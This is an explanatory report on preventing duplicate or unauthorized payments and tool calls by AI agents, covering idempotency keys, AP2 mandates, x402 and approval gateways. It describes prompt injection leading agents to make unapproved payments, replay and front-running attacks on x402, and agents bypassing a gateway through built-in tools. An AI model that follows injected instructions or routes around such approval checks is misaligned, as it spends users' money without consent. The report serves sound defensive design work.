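Stripe, which processes online payments for other businesses, advises clients in *Advanced error handling* to retry an unanswered request with the same idempotency key and parameters, and only within the first 24 hours. Stripe keeps each key for at least 24 hours and may delete it at any time after that. A request that reuses a deleted key can execute as a new one.

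Suppose the agent's software sends the $500 invoice payment through Stripe at 10:00 and receives no reply. The table shows how much the supplier receives, depending on whether the first request reached Stripe.

| What the software does next | If the first request paid | If the first request never arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Gives up | $500 | $0 |
| Retries without a key | $1,000 | $500 |
| Retries with the original key within 24 hours | $500 | $500 |
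| Retries with the original key after Stripe deletes it | $1,000 | $500 |
| Retries with a new key | $1,000 | $500 |

Only a retry that uses the original key, while Stripe still holds it, pays the right amount whether or not the first attempt succeeded. The software can therefore retry without checking what happened. But it must create the key before the first attempt and save it where a restart won't erase it.

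After 24 hours, Stripe advises against retrying with either the old key or a new one. A retry with the old key would be harmless if Stripe still had that key on record, but the client can't count on that. A person or program has to look up the payment instead, using Stripe's records or the notifications it sends when a payment changes. This is easier if the original request included an identifier from the client's own system, such as the invoice number. If the search doesn't show whether the payment went through, Stripe says to contact its support staff before repeating the operation.

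Other providers keep keys for different periods. Chargebee, which handles subscription billing, recognizes a repeated request for only 30 minutes, while Lead Bank keeps keys for 48 hours. The newer version of Stripe's interface keeps them for 30 days. Software that waits an hour for a network fault to clear could retry safely with Lead Bank but pay twice through Chargebee.

### When the first result is an error

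Returning the first result is less helpful when that result is an error. Stripe warns that after a 500 error, which signals a fault on its own servers, the payment may or may not have gone through. The older version of Stripe's API stores this error like any other result, so a retry with the same key returns the same error until Stripe deletes the stored result, even if Stripe has since repaired the payment.

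The key still prevents a second charge in this situation, but the client cannot use it to find out whether the first charge succeeded. If the agent's software treats the stored error as proof of failure and sends a new request with a new key, the supplier may receive $1,000. Stripe again advises looking up the payment before trying anything else.

A 409 error means the first request is still running. The client should wait and then retry with the same key, because a new key could start a second payment.

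Some errors leave no stored result. According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, Stripe saves a result only after it begins to execute the request. If it rejects a request because a required field is missing, no payment has started, and the client can correct the field and try again. Lead Bank's documentation is less definite about failures: if a client retries with the same key, the bank may attempt the operation again, depending on the error.

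The table below compares these mechanisms. "State" means the information that someone must store for the check to work.

| Mechanism | What it binds | Who checks it | State it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip card cryptogram | The amount, currency, date, unpredictable number and counter to one card | The issuer | A secret key in the card and a copy at the issuer |
| Card transaction counter | Each cryptogram to one place in the card's sequence of payments | The issuer | The current count in the card, and the values the issuer has seen from it |
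| Unpredictable number | The cryptogram to the time of payment, if nobody could predict the number | The issuer checks that it matches the cryptogram, but cannot check how the terminal generated it | The terminal's number for the current payment |
| Dynamic linking | The authentication code to an amount and a payee | The payer's bank | The details the payer approved, and a record of used codes |
| Idempotency key | Repeated requests to the result of the first | The server that receives the request | The key, the request's contents or fingerprint, and the result, until the key expires |

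## Do the payment protocols built for AI agents require fresh approval of each purchase?

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), Coinbase's x402 and Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol are among the payment protocols that companies have published for AI agents since 2025, and none of the three requires a person to approve every purchase. Card payments and bank transfers are usually designed for a person who is there to enter a PIN or approve an amount, but an agent may buy things when nobody is watching. AP2 lets a user either approve one exact purchase or set limits in advance. With x402, which comes from a cryptocurrency company, an agent's software can sign each payment without asking anyone. Visa's protocol lets a merchant identify the agent.

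### Mandates in the Agent Payments Protocol

Google announced AP2 in September 2025 and released the latest version, 0.2, on 28 April 2026, according to PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments*. That version added support for purchases made in the user's absence. Google also donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association best known for login standards. A FIDO working group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa is using it as a foundation for the alliance's own payment specifications.

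AP2 is built on mandates, which are signed statements of what an agent may buy or pay. A checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant. A payment mandate covers the payment and goes to the credential provider (such as a digital wallet), the card network and the merchant's payment processor.

Either type of mandate can be open or closed. A closed mandate authorizes one exact purchase, such as a particular $500 order. An open mandate sets limits on products, merchants or amounts, and the agent chooses a purchase within those limits.

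AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires every other party to treat the agent as a potential attacker. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, this is because developers cannot yet prevent prompt injection, in which the model follows instructions contained in text the agent reads, such as a product description. The agent therefore can't be the one to record the user's consent. The user gives consent on a trusted surface, which is a screen, such as one in a wallet app, that is controlled by ordinary code without a language model.

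Suppose the agent is ordering $500 of parts from a supplier's online shop while the manager is available. A typical purchase works like this:

1. The agent fills a cart. The merchant returns a signed checkout, which lists the goods, the price and an order number.
2. The agent drafts a checkout mandate and a payment mandate and passes them to the trusted surface.
3. The trusted surface shows the manager the purchase, confirms the manager's identity (with a fingerprint, for example) and signs both mandates.
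4. The agent sends the payment mandate to the credential provider, which verifies it and returns a payment token for this purchase.
5. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandate to the merchant. The merchant compares the mandate with the current cart and asks its payment processor to collect the money.
6. The processor and the merchant each issue a signed receipt.

Both mandates contain the same hash of the merchant's signed checkout. If anyone changes the price or the goods, the hash changes, so a mandate for the $500 order cannot pay for a $5,000 one. The hash protects the goods as well as the amount and the payee, which are all that the dynamic linking rule covers. Two otherwise identical orders have different hashes because each has its own order number, so a merchant could use the hash as an idempotency key and refuse to fill the same order twice.

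In this mode the manager approves each purchase, but the approval can go out of date because an expiry time is optional in a closed payment mandate. Suppose the manager approves at 10:00 and the agent pays at 16:00. The merchant has to check that the mandate matches its latest checkout, which would reveal a new price but not that the manager no longer needs the parts.

### Purchases while the user is away

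When the manager will be away, the trusted surface displays and signs open mandates instead. These contain the agent's public key, so a thief who copies them cannot use them without the agent's private key. Once the agent has found a suitable purchase, it signs the closed mandates itself and sends them with the open ones. The merchant and the payment companies then check that the purchase is within the manager's limits.

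In AP2's sample data, an agent buys $199 sneakers under a $200 limit. The open mandates last for one hour, and the agent signs the closed payment mandate 13 seconds after the open one is issued. The one-hour limit is only an example, and AP2 recommends the shortest period in which the agent can finish its task, which could be weeks if the user is waiting for a price to fall.

| | User present | User absent |
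|---|---|---|
| What the user approves | One exact checkout and its payment | Limits on the checkout and payment |
| When the user approves | After the merchant has signed the checkout | Before the agent has chosen a purchase |
| Who signs the closed mandates | The trusted surface, for the user | The agent |
| What the merchant and payment companies receive | Closed mandates | Closed mandates and the open ones behind them |

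A merchant can require the first mode. If it cannot tell whether a purchase meets the user's limits, it can return an error that sends the agent back to the user for approval of the exact checkout.

The user may also change their mind before an open mandate expires. AP2 recommends that the shopping agent provide a way to manage active mandates, but does not cover managing them through a separate wallet or another trusted surface outside the agent. The user may therefore have to withdraw permission through the same agent that the protocol treats as a potential attacker.

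### Who enforces single use?

Suppose the manager signs open mandates for one order of parts costing up to $600, and the agent then signs two orders for $500 each. Each order has its own signed checkout and is within the limit, so both will pass unless someone has kept a record of the first.

Under version 0.2 of the specification, a shopping agent that has presented an open mandate must not present another until it receives a receipt showing that the merchant or payment company rejected the first attempt. The rule's stated purpose is to prevent an agent from approving several checkouts with one open mandate.

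The agent has to enforce the rule on itself, which is a weakness. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* describes the threat as a shopping agent that is malicious or compromised by prompt injection, but makes the "non-deterministic portion" of that agent responsible for avoiding overlapping mandates. Read literally, that is the part containing the language model. The wording may be a mistake, because the same page says the model must not be able to tamper with the receipts. AP2's *Implementation Considerations* suggests a better arrangement, in which ordinary code checks each closed mandate before signing it.

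That arrangement can work well if the code controls the agent's key and keeps its own record of mandates. The code would then reject a manipulated model's request for a second signature. However, the agent's provider runs this code, and a merchant that receives a correctly signed mandate cannot tell whether the check took place.

The payment companies could provide an independent check. If the agent places its two orders with different merchants, neither merchant knows about the other order, but a credential provider that handles both payments can see that they rely on the same open mandate. Under AP2, credential providers, networks and processors "MAY" reject overlapping mandates, so the check is optional.

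Two of AP2's limits require a record of earlier payments. A budget caps the total that an agent can spend under a mandate, and a recurrence limit sets how often the agent can reuse the mandate and, optionally, how many times. A $600 budget would stop a second $500 order, but a $600 amount limit would not, because it applies to each payment separately. The credential provider and any card network involved have to check these limits, so each needs a complete record of what the agent has already spent.

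A nonce would not solve this problem. The closed mandates in AP2's examples contain a nonce and an audience field, which names the intended recipient. But AP2's *Agent Authorization* gives verifiers only three steps: check the chain of signatures, check that the agent has not altered any values the user fixed, and check every limit. It does not mention the nonce, the audience or any record of past mandates.

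Any such check would have to come from the first step, for which AP2 relies on a separate draft standard, *Delegate SD-JWT* (Oliver, 2026). Even then, a nonce check would catch a copy of a closed mandate but not a second order.

AP2's receipts have a similar limitation. After a successful purchase, the agent is supposed to store the receipt and narrow or retire the open mandate, so the agent holds the main record of what it has used. If a receipt never arrives, the agent is supposed to stop, which prevents a second purchase but may leave the task unfinished. If operators restore the agent from an earlier backup, the receipt may be missing even if it arrived.

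### A verifier with its own memory

Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, proposed taking this job away from the agent. The researchers work at eBay and published their study in February 2026, before AP2's version 0.2. Their verifier is a gateway between agents and merchants. It is meant to counter four threats:

- An attacker or a faulty retry loop submits the same mandate several times.
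- An attacker redirects a mandate from one task or merchant to another.
- A mandate exposes details of a purchase, which an attacker uses to replay or redirect it.
- Someone with access to logs or monitoring data finds a valid mandate there and submits it again.

The verifier first checks the mandate's signature and age. It then calculates a context hash from the request:

**H = SHA-256(task ‖ agent ‖ merchant ‖ scope)**

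SHA-256 is a standard hash function, and ‖ means joining the values. The scope is the kind of action the mandate permits. The resulting hash has to match one that the signer put in the mandate, so a mandate for one merchant fails at another.

Finally, the verifier looks for the mandate's nonce in a registry and adds it if it is new. The lookup and the addition have to be one atomic operation, so no other request can come between them. Otherwise, if two copies of the mandate arrive together, the verifier could treat both as new.

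Lan and colleagues tested the verifier in a simulation with a mock merchant. It stopped all the attacks and rejected no legitimate requests, while a baseline verifier stopped none of the attacks. When they tested the two new checks separately, the nonce registry stopped repeated use in the same context but let redirected mandates through, and the context hash did the reverse.

The 0% result comes from a baseline that the researchers built from their own reading of the AP2 specification, so it does not measure how often real AP2 systems accept a replay. The baseline checked only signatures and expiry times and kept no record of earlier mandates, so it was certain to fail the replay tests. It might do better against redirection under version 0.2, which requires a merchant to compare the mandate with a checkout that the merchant itself signed. The experiment does show that the two new checks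 work together as designed.

The checks were fast. At 10,000 transactions a second, the verifier took about 3.8 milliseconds per request. In a separate breakdown, checking the signature took 2.5 milliseconds, the nonce registry 1.0 and the context hash 0.2. Any verifier has to check the signature, so the nonce and context checks added only about 1.2 milliseconds.

Lan and colleagues' memory estimate is too low, though probably not by enough to matter. Their registry reached about 12 megabytes, and they conclude that its size depends on peak traffic rather than the total number of transactions. But the test lasted only ten seconds, so at 10,000 transactions a second the registry never held more than about 100,000 nonces. With the 60-second window they propose, it would hold 600,000 and need about 72 megabytes.

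### A mandate dated in the future

The registry also has a more serious flaw. The verifier rejects a mandate if its timestamp is more than 60 seconds old, but does not reject one dated in the future. It deletes each nonce 60 seconds after first use, so it can delete a future-dated mandate's nonce while the timestamp is still acceptable. The same problem is why some network protocols need to remember a nonce for 2W.

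A mandate timestamped 30 seconds in the future, for example, remains usable for 30 seconds after the verifier no longer has a record of it. An agent that deliberately timestamps a mandate an hour ahead could submit it about once a minute for that hour and have it accepted roughly 60 times. The simulated attacks did not include this case.

The verifier can easily fix this flaw by rejecting timestamps more than a few seconds ahead of its own clock and keeping each nonce until the mandate's timestamp is too old to be accepted. Lan and colleagues do suggest allowing for clock errors of up to five seconds in either direction.

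Even with this fix, the registry would reject a legitimate retry after a lost reply, as any nonce check would. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that their verifier also cannot stop an attacker who manipulates a legitimate agent into obtaining a valid mandate for the wrong purpose.

### x402 and the difference between paying and receiving

x402 is a protocol for small payments over the web, which Coinbase released in May 2025. Its name comes from 402 ("Payment Required"), a web status code that had gone largely unused. Payments usually use a stablecoin, a digital token designed to keep a steady value, such as one dollar. The transfers take place on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers maintain together.

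Li, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol*, describe how an agent might buy weather data:

1. The agent requests the data. The server replies with status 402 and a price, such as $0.01.
2. The agent's software signs an authorization to transfer that amount and sends the request again with the authorization attached.
3. The server passes the authorization to a facilitator, a service that checks it and submits the transfer to the blockchain.
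4. Once the transfer goes through, the server sends the data.

An x402 payment takes seconds and needs no human intervention. The signature shows that someone with the agent's key authorized the transfer, but not that a person approved the purchase. A user who wants limits has to set them elsewhere, for example in the wallet software that holds the key. AP2's documentation includes a sample in which an agent pays through x402 under the user's mandates.

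Each authorization contains a nonce and a validity window. The program that manages the stablecoin on the blockchain records every nonce a payer has used and rejects a second transfer with the same one. All the computers that maintain the blockchain share this record, so x402 avoids the problem of servers that have separate lists of nonces.

The blockchain protects the buyer's money by letting only one transfer succeed per authorization, but it doesn't control what the web server delivers. A server that receives several copies of one authorization may send the data each time. Li and colleagues first tested this on their own server, which kept no record of used payments. When they sent the same payment 5, 10 or 50 times, the server delivered the data every time.

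The researchers then tested a live server that was not their own, on Base Sepolia, a test network where the coins have no real value. They sent 1,000 copies of one payment at the same moment. In the round with the strongest result, the server delivered the resource 248 times for a single transfer of $0.001. They estimated the number of transfers from the change in the payer's balance. The test shows that the flaw exists outside the laboratory, but the figure is a maximum from one server and is little evidence of how common the problem is.

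Li and colleagues also examined three software kits for building x402 services. None of them tied a payment to a particular resource. On one live server, an authorization signed for one resource also worked for three others. One kit could send the resource before trying to collect payment, so a buyer could get the resource even if the transfer later failed. Another kit was safe against simple copies in its slower mode, which completes the transfer before responding.

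### Paying without receiving

A buyer can also pay and receive nothing. The stablecoin program accepts a valid authorization from anyone, so a network intermediary that sees one can submit it before the facilitator does. Li and colleagues did this on the test network. The transfer succeeded, but when the server tried to use the same authorization, the blockchain rejected it because the nonce had already been used. The server replied with status 402, even though the buyer had paid $0.0001 in test currency.

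An agent's software may treat the second 402 reply as an ordinary request for payment and sign a new authorization with a new nonce. The blockchain would process this as a separate payment, so the buyer would pay twice for one resource. Before signing again, the software should check on the blockchain whether the first nonce has been used.

Li and colleagues recommend that each authorization name the facilitator allowed to submit it, and that the payment program reject submissions from anyone else. This would stop an intermediary from submitting the authorization first. It would not help if the facilitator completes the transfer but its reply to the server gets lost.

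### Claiming the payment and the resource together

To stop repeated deliveries, Li and colleagues propose that the buyer's signature cover an identifier for the resource. Before releasing anything, the server would check that the identifier matches the request, then record the payment and resource as a pair in one atomic step. If the pair were already on record, the server would refuse the request. If 1,000 copies of a request arrived at once, only one could record the pair.

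The server needs to both check the signed resource identifier and record the pair. If it only recorded the pair, a buyer could use one payment to claim the weather data and then a map, since those would be two different pairs. A server that checked the identifier but recorded nothing would let the buyer download the weather data repeatedly with the same payment.

The server also has to keep the claim long enough. In Li and colleagues' formal analysis, the server accepts timestamps up to W before or after its own clock and must keep each claim for longer than W. That can still be too short, because the 2W rule for nonces also applies to claims. Their proof covers only the period before the claim expires, so it doesn't rule out a later copy. A server that waits for a successful transfer before delivering would still catch the copy, because the blockchain records the nonce, but a server that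 delivers first would miss it.

As with a nonce, the server refuses an honest buyer who retries after a failed connection. In the researchers' sample code, this can happen even if the server delivered nothing, because the server makes the claim before the facilitator verifies the payment and does not release the claim if verification fails. An idempotency key would handle a lost response better.

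Li and colleagues privately reported several of the flaws to Coinbase, including the missing link between payments and resources. Their paper appeared in May 2026, and developers may have changed the affected software since.

### Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol helps merchants distinguish a customer's shopping agent from other automated visitors. The agent signs its web requests with a key that identifies it. Each signature is valid for a short time and includes a nonce that the merchant should accept only once. By checking the signature, its expiry time and the nonce, a merchant can identify the agent that sent a request and reject copies of that request.

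AP2 leaves the identification of trusted agents to other protocols, so a merchant could use AP2 alongside Visa's protocol. Visa's signature by itself is not evidence that the manager approved a particular $500 order. It also does not stop an agent that has lost its record of the order from placing it again in a newly signed request, so the merchant has to recognise the duplicate order.

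## Where in an agent's loop should the check sit, and what should it check?

AP2 relies largely on the agent's provider to stop one mandate from paying for two orders, and x402 relies on a blockchain to reject a second transfer. When an agent deletes files or sends email, no payment network is involved. Its operator can instead put a gateway between the agent and its tools that gets a person's confirmation for each consequential action.

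### Why the check belongs at the tool

An operator could check earlier in the loop, for example by instructing the model to refuse unauthorized requests. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) tested 15 models against eight attacks. A model counted as refusing an attack only if it made no dangerous tool call in any of five runs. Of the 14 models that completed the test, one refused all eight attacks and two refused only three.

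Reviewing each add-on before installing it can miss a harmful one, as *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains. Suppose an add-on emails whatever text the model writes. One version comes with instructions to fill in a fixed template, and another with instructions to copy a password into the message. Both have the same code, so a code review cannot tell them apart. The gateway can still stop the email because it has the finished message just before the email tool runs.

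A check at the tool helps only if the agent has no other way to act. When Kodathala left the built-in tools of two agent programs switched on, the model used them for the sensitive action and never contacted the gateway. The strongest remedy in the paper is to keep passwords and access keys only on the gateway. The agent then doesn't have the bank's access key, so it can pay the supplier only through the gateway. The gateway should also run on a separate machine, because a manipulated agent may be able to alter a check that runs on its own machine.

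### Six steps from proposal to receipt

A general design for any consequential action works like this:

1. The agent proposes a call, with a tool name and arguments.
2. The gateway puts the call in canonical form, one standard way of writing an action, and computes its hash.
3. The gateway issues a challenge containing a new nonce and an expiry time. It saves these with the hash in its ledger, a durable record of each authorization and how far it has been used.
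4. A trusted screen, which the model cannot control, shows the action to the right person. If the person confirms, their device computes the hash of the displayed action and signs it with the nonce and expiry time.
5. The gateway checks the signature. In one atomic step, it then checks that the nonce is unused and marks it as used.
6. The gateway runs the tool, saves the receipt and returns it to the agent.

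In pseudocode:

```
propose(call):
    action  = canonical(person, agent, tool, arguments, target, policy)
    nonce   = 128 random bits
    expires = now + 5 minutes
    ledger.add(nonce, action, SHA256(action), expires,
               new idempotency key, "waiting")
    trusted_screen.show(action, nonce, expires)

confirm(nonce, signature):
    entry = ledger.find(nonce)                # refuse if missing
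    check the person's signature over (entry.hash, nonce, entry.expires)
    atomically:
        refuse unless entry is "waiting", unexpired
            and made under the current policy
        mark entry "used"
    receipt = tool.run(entry.action, entry.idempotency_key)
    ledger.save(nonce, receipt)
    return receipt
```

The $500 invoice would go through the gateway as follows:

| Time | Event | Ledger entry |
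|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The agent proposes paying $500 for invoice 1042 | Waiting, expires at 10:05 |
| 10:02 | The manager confirms on a phone | Used |
| 10:02 | The bank pays and replies | Used, with receipt |
| 10:03 | A copy of the confirmation arrives | No change, and the gateway refuses the copy |

The gateway runs the action stored in its ledger, so the agent cannot raise the amount to $5,000 after the manager confirms. If the agent waits until 16:00 to propose the payment, the manager sees the request then and may notice that the supplier has cancelled. If the manager confirms at 10:02 but the bank is down, the gateway should stop trying when the confirmation expires. A later attempt would need a new confirmation.

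The gateway marks the nonce as used before it contacts the bank. If it waited for the bank's reply, a second copy of the confirmation could arrive in the meantime and pass the check. But after a crash just after step 5, the confirmation is used and the payment may not have been made, so someone has to look up the payment before trying again.

Canonical form needs care because equivalent calls can be written differently. One might list the amount before the payee, and another might give the amount as $500.00 instead of $500. Kodathala's software sorts a message's fields and removes spaces before signing, which makes the order consistent but not the amount. A payment gateway also needs rules for each field's value, such as writing amounts in cents and replacing the supplier's name with an account number.

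Schrock (2026), in *An Authorization Evidence Challenge for High-Risk Agent Actions*, requires the verifier to compute the hash from the action it is about to allow, rather than accept one from the agent. Schrock also requires software to reject any challenge that contains the same field twice. A gateway should apply the same rule to tool calls. If a call listed the amount as $500 and then as $5,000, the approver's phone might display $500 while the bank paid $5,000.

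In some systems, one program approves a tool call and another runs it. In Chio's *execution_nonce.rs*, part of a software library for controlling tool calls, the approving program signs a nonce that is valid for 30 seconds. The server that runs the tool must present this nonce before it acts, and the approving program rejects the nonce if it has expired or already been used. It marks the nonce as used only after all its other checks, so a request with a forged signature cannot use up a genuine nonce. The feature is off by default.

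### Keeping the key and the nonces away from the model

If the model could use the manager's signing key, a malicious instruction hidden in an invoice could lead the model to produce a valid confirmation without the manager. The key therefore belongs on the manager's device, which should use it only after the manager confirms. The gateway's own keys need similar protection. In PACE's design, the component that prepares evidence for an action cannot use the keys that authenticate the log and the execution permission.

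The model should not issue nonces either. A nonce that the agent chose would not show when the manager confirmed, which is the same problem as with the predictable numbers in cash machines. A gateway that issues the nonces also has a list of the valid ones and can refuse all others.

Who issues the nonces also affects what happens if the gateway loses its records. A gateway that accepts only nonces on its own list will refuse old confirmations, because their nonces are no longer listed, but one that accepts any nonce it has no record of will treat old confirmations as new until their timestamps expire.

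### What the confirmation should cover

The hash in step 2 should cover every detail that could change who is acting, what happens or whether the company allows it. The expiry time can be in the hash or beside it, as long as the signature covers both. Each missing field permits a different misuse:

| Field | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
| Person | A confirmation from a colleague with no authority over payments works as well as the manager's |
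| Agent | Another agent that obtains the confirmation can use it first |
| Tool | A confirmation for scheduling a payment also works for sending it at once |
| Full arguments | The agent can change the amount to $5,000 or substitute another invoice |
| Target | A confirmation for deleting records from a test database also works on the live one |
| Time | A confirmation from 10:00 still works at 16:00 or the following month |
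| Policy version | The company starts requiring two approvals at 11:00, but a single approval from 10:00 still works |

The target needs its own field because it may come from the software's settings instead of the call's arguments. Two calls to delete the same customer record can look identical even though one goes to the test database and the other to the live one.

Chio ties each nonce to the agent, the permission it is using, the server, the tool and a hash of the arguments. One of its automated tests issues a nonce for reading a file and confirms that it cannot be used to write one. Chio leaves out the policy version, but the nonce's 30-second lifetime limits how long an approval can outlast a change in the rules. Including the version also has a drawback, because every policy change then cancels all pending confirmations.

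The check should cover the action's arguments, because a description in ordinary language can leave them out. A July draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF, 2026) requires an approval token to contain the text that the person read, but makes including one concrete request optional. Without that request, a text such as "Pay the supplier" does not specify the amount.

### aiAuthZ ties a call to a human turn

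Kodathala's gateway, aiAuthZ, requires a signature on each message a user sends to the agent. The user's software computes a message authentication code over the user's identity, the session, a hash of the message, a random nonce and the time. The gateway accepts the message if the code is correct, the time is within a 300-second window and the nonce is new. All copies of the gateway must share one record of nonces.

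An accepted message becomes the session's "active message" for a limited time. Every tool call must cite the message's identifier, and the gateway applies the sender's permissions. A stranger's text in a shared channel or a web page therefore cannot give the agent the owner's permissions, even if it claims to come from the owner.

Suppose the manager sends a signed message at 10:00 asking the agent to pay the supplier. The agent pays and cites that message, but the bank's reply gets lost. The agent then pays again and cites the same message. Both calls pass the check, because the nonce stops someone from submitting the manager's message twice but does not limit how many tool calls can cite it. The signature also covers the message's text, not the payment's details, so the agent could pay $5,000 if the gateway's general rules allow it.

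The problem gets worse when the manager sends a new message. If at 10:04 the manager asks about tomorrow's meetings, that question becomes the active message, and the agent can cite it to make another payment. The gateway limits how often an agent can use each tool, but a limit high enough for several legitimate payments an hour can also let a duplicate through. To tie the permission to one action, the manager would have to sign the payment's hash, and the gateway would have to accept that signature only once.

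Kodathala's results are evidence for the identity check. With the gateway in place, none of the dangerous calls in the 15-model test got through, although Kodathala acknowledges that this follows from a policy that denies those tools to outsiders. A more informative comparison used nine cases of agent failure. The full design stopped all nine, while a version that checked arguments but not the user's identity stopped four and missed the five that involved impersonation. The case studies tested repeated actions by an authorized user only once, with an endless loop that the rate limit stopped.

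In a banking test, the gateway allowed payments only to known payees, so it blocked one legitimate payment to a new payee. Asking the manager to confirm new payees would avoid refusing them all.

### PACE accepts one certificate at a time

The PACE paper describes a stricter protocol, in which each proposed call needs a certificate recording the evidence for allowing it. The verifier numbers the certificates and accepts only the next number. If the last accepted certificate was number 41, the verifier accepts 42 and refuses 41 and 43. IPsec's sliding window, in contrast, lets messages arrive out of order.

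The verifier recomputes the evidence and issues a single-use token. The token covers the attempt's identifier, the certificate number, a hash of the proposed call and the current versions of the policy and the system's recorded state. The executor, which runs the tool, checks these against its records and marks the token as used in one atomic operation. A certificate that is sent again fails because its number is out of date, and the executor rejects a copied token because it has already been used.

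Only one attempt can be open at a time across the whole system. This makes the order of actions clear, but it is slow. If the bank takes 30 seconds to reply to each payment, the system can make only two payments a minute, and every other tool call has to wait.

Li and colleagues list nine assumptions behind the PACE protocol, which amount to the following conditions:

- Nobody can forge the authentication codes or find two inputs with the same hash, and every record has only one possible reading.
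- Attempt identifiers never repeat.
- Operations on the shared records happen as if one at a time.
- Nobody can return the counters and version numbers to earlier values.
- The system saves a record of each call before sending it, and that record survives a crash.
- The executor sends exactly the approved data and keeps the resources involved from changing until it finishes.
- Every change to the relevant data goes through the gateway or raises the version number before the next certificate.

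The last condition may be the hardest to meet in an ordinary company. If a colleague edits the supplier's bank details directly in a database that the gateway does not monitor, the version number stays the same and the certificate still looks current.

Li and colleagues tested a version of PACE without this protocol, which checks for outdated decisions only within one running program. That version had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for the lowest in 14, but the attacks were attempts to manipulate the agent, such as prompt injection. These results therefore provide little evidence of how well the numbered certificates would work.

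The paper also distinguishes between a token being used once and an action taking effect exactly once. If an agent loses track of the $500 payment and proposes it again, it can get certificate 43 and a new token, as long as the user's original request still appears to permit the payment.

### Can a timestamp replace the memory?

Some designs avoid storing used nonces. Ratify's *Challenges & freshness* describes a protocol for delegating authority to agents in which the verifier sends a random challenge and the current time, and the agent signs both. The verifier then checks the signature and requires the time to be less than five minutes old, but keeps no record of which challenges it has issued or accepted.

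Ratify gives practical reasons for this choice. Drones, vehicles and other devices may have to verify a request while offline. Servers that verify requests together would need a shared record, and each check would add to the database load. The documentation says the time check "completely eliminates" replay, but the same page says a possible replay within five minutes is acceptable for the kinds of action the protocol targets.

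With a five-minute window, a faulty message queue that sends ten copies of a payment request a second could make 3,000 payments before the timestamp expires. Ratify suggests a 30-second window for financial actions, but that would still allow 300. For applications that need each request to count only once, it recommends adding a request identifier and checking for duplicates in the application. This moves the job of storing past requests' identifiers to the application.

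A March version of *AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026), a protocol for agents' access to online services, took a similar approach. A server had to reject a signed request if its timestamp was more than 60 seconds from the server's clock, but did not have to keep a record of the request. The protocol required a check for repeats only for one type of token, which the agent exchanges for permission. By default, the signature did not cover the request's contents, though a service could require it to.

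Kodathala, Schrock and Chio all require a record of used nonces. For payments and deletions, the case for this is stronger than the case for timestamps alone, because a timestamp cannot distinguish the first copy of a request from the second. Even a deletion can be unsafe to repeat, because if someone restores the file after the first deletion, a copy of the request can delete it again.

Replay checks can also work offline if each command names the one drone that may accept it, because that drone can keep its own list of used nonces. If a restart erases the list, the drone can wait until all earlier commands have expired before accepting any more. In Ratify's example, the agent signs data that names the agent but not the verifier, so a second verifier might also accept a copy.

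Similarly, Schrock allows a group of servers to split up the nonces as long as exactly one server is responsible for each nonce. The other servers must check with that server before accepting the nonce. For harmless calls, such as repeated searches, a timestamp alone may be enough.

### When the store is unreachable

A gateway that cannot reach its record of nonces cannot tell whether a confirmation has already been used. It should then refuse any consequential action, which engineers call failing closed. Chio denies the call if its store returns an error. Schrock forbids a verifier from starting a new local list during an outage, because every old nonce would look new on an empty list.

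If the store is unavailable, the gateway should tell the agent so rather than report the confirmation as a replay. An agent that receives a replay error may conclude that the supplier has been paid, even though the gateway has not confirmed this. Schrock requires this distinction and lets a server report a replay only if the server responsible for the nonce confirms that the nonce has already been used.

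An outage can also begin after the store has marked the nonce as used but before the gateway receives the answer. The gateway still must not run the tool. When the store comes back, the gateway may find a used nonce for a payment it never sent, and the manager will have to confirm again. This is inconvenient, but if the gateway assumed the write had failed and asked another store, it could send the payment twice.

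If the check fails closed, anyone who can disable the store can also stop the company's payments. The operator can let harmless calls continue and give staff a separate way to make urgent payments, such as the bank's own website. Those payments need to go into the ledger as well, or the agent may repeat them when service returns.

A nonce store can miss a replay even while it is running. Kodathala warns that the single-machine version of aiAuthZ's store does not share nonces between copies of the gateway, so each copy could accept the same message. Chio's in-memory store holds 16,384 nonces by default and discards the oldest when it is full. At more than about 546 calls a second, it can discard a nonce less than 30 seconds after use, when the nonce may still be valid. Schrock forbids discarding a live record to make room, so a full store has to refuse new work.

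### What the current standards offer

Schrock's proposal is an individual draft at the IETF, an internet standards body. Anyone can submit such a draft, and it has no formal standing as a standard. The August 2026 version is intended to inform rather than set a standard, and it expires on 11 February 2027.

The draft describes what a service should return when it refuses an action for lack of evidence. The reply is a challenge that might request a human approval no more than 300 seconds old, and it includes a nonce, an expiry time and hashes of the action and the policy. The nonce limits the agent to one attempt at answering each challenge, even if the evidence turns out to be inadequate. It doesn't limit how many times the service can perform the action, so a service that adopted this draft would still need something like the ledger to prevent a second payment.

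Nelson (2026), in *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization*, proposes that the user sign a receipt listing the actions an agent may take. This is another individual draft, which expires on 15 December 2026. Its explanation and pseudocode give different replay rules. The rule in the explanation blocks a receipt only if another check of the same receipt is in progress, so an agent could make two payments one after the other. The pseudocode blocks any second use in the same session, which could stop an agent after the first of several permitted actions. The agent could still reuse the receipt in a new session.

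Nelson's draft also makes the agent responsible for the checks, so an operator would have to move them into a separate gateway to protect against a manipulated model. AAuth is also still an individual draft. Hardt released version 11, which expires on 29 March 2027, on 25 September 2026.

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) reports that the version dated 28 July 2026 was still the latest in early September. That version removed sessions, so each request is self-contained and can go to any copy of a server. The protocol's sample tool call (Model Context Protocol, 2026) includes the tool's name, its arguments and the client's identity, but no nonce, timestamp or idempotency key.

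The new version also lets a tool pause a call to ask for more information. The client resumes by sending the call again, so a badly written tool could do the same work twice, as TinyFish's *The protocol learned to stop and ask* points out. TinyFish quotes the US National Security Agency, which warned in guidance in May, before this version came out, that idempotency "is not directly enforced by MCP".

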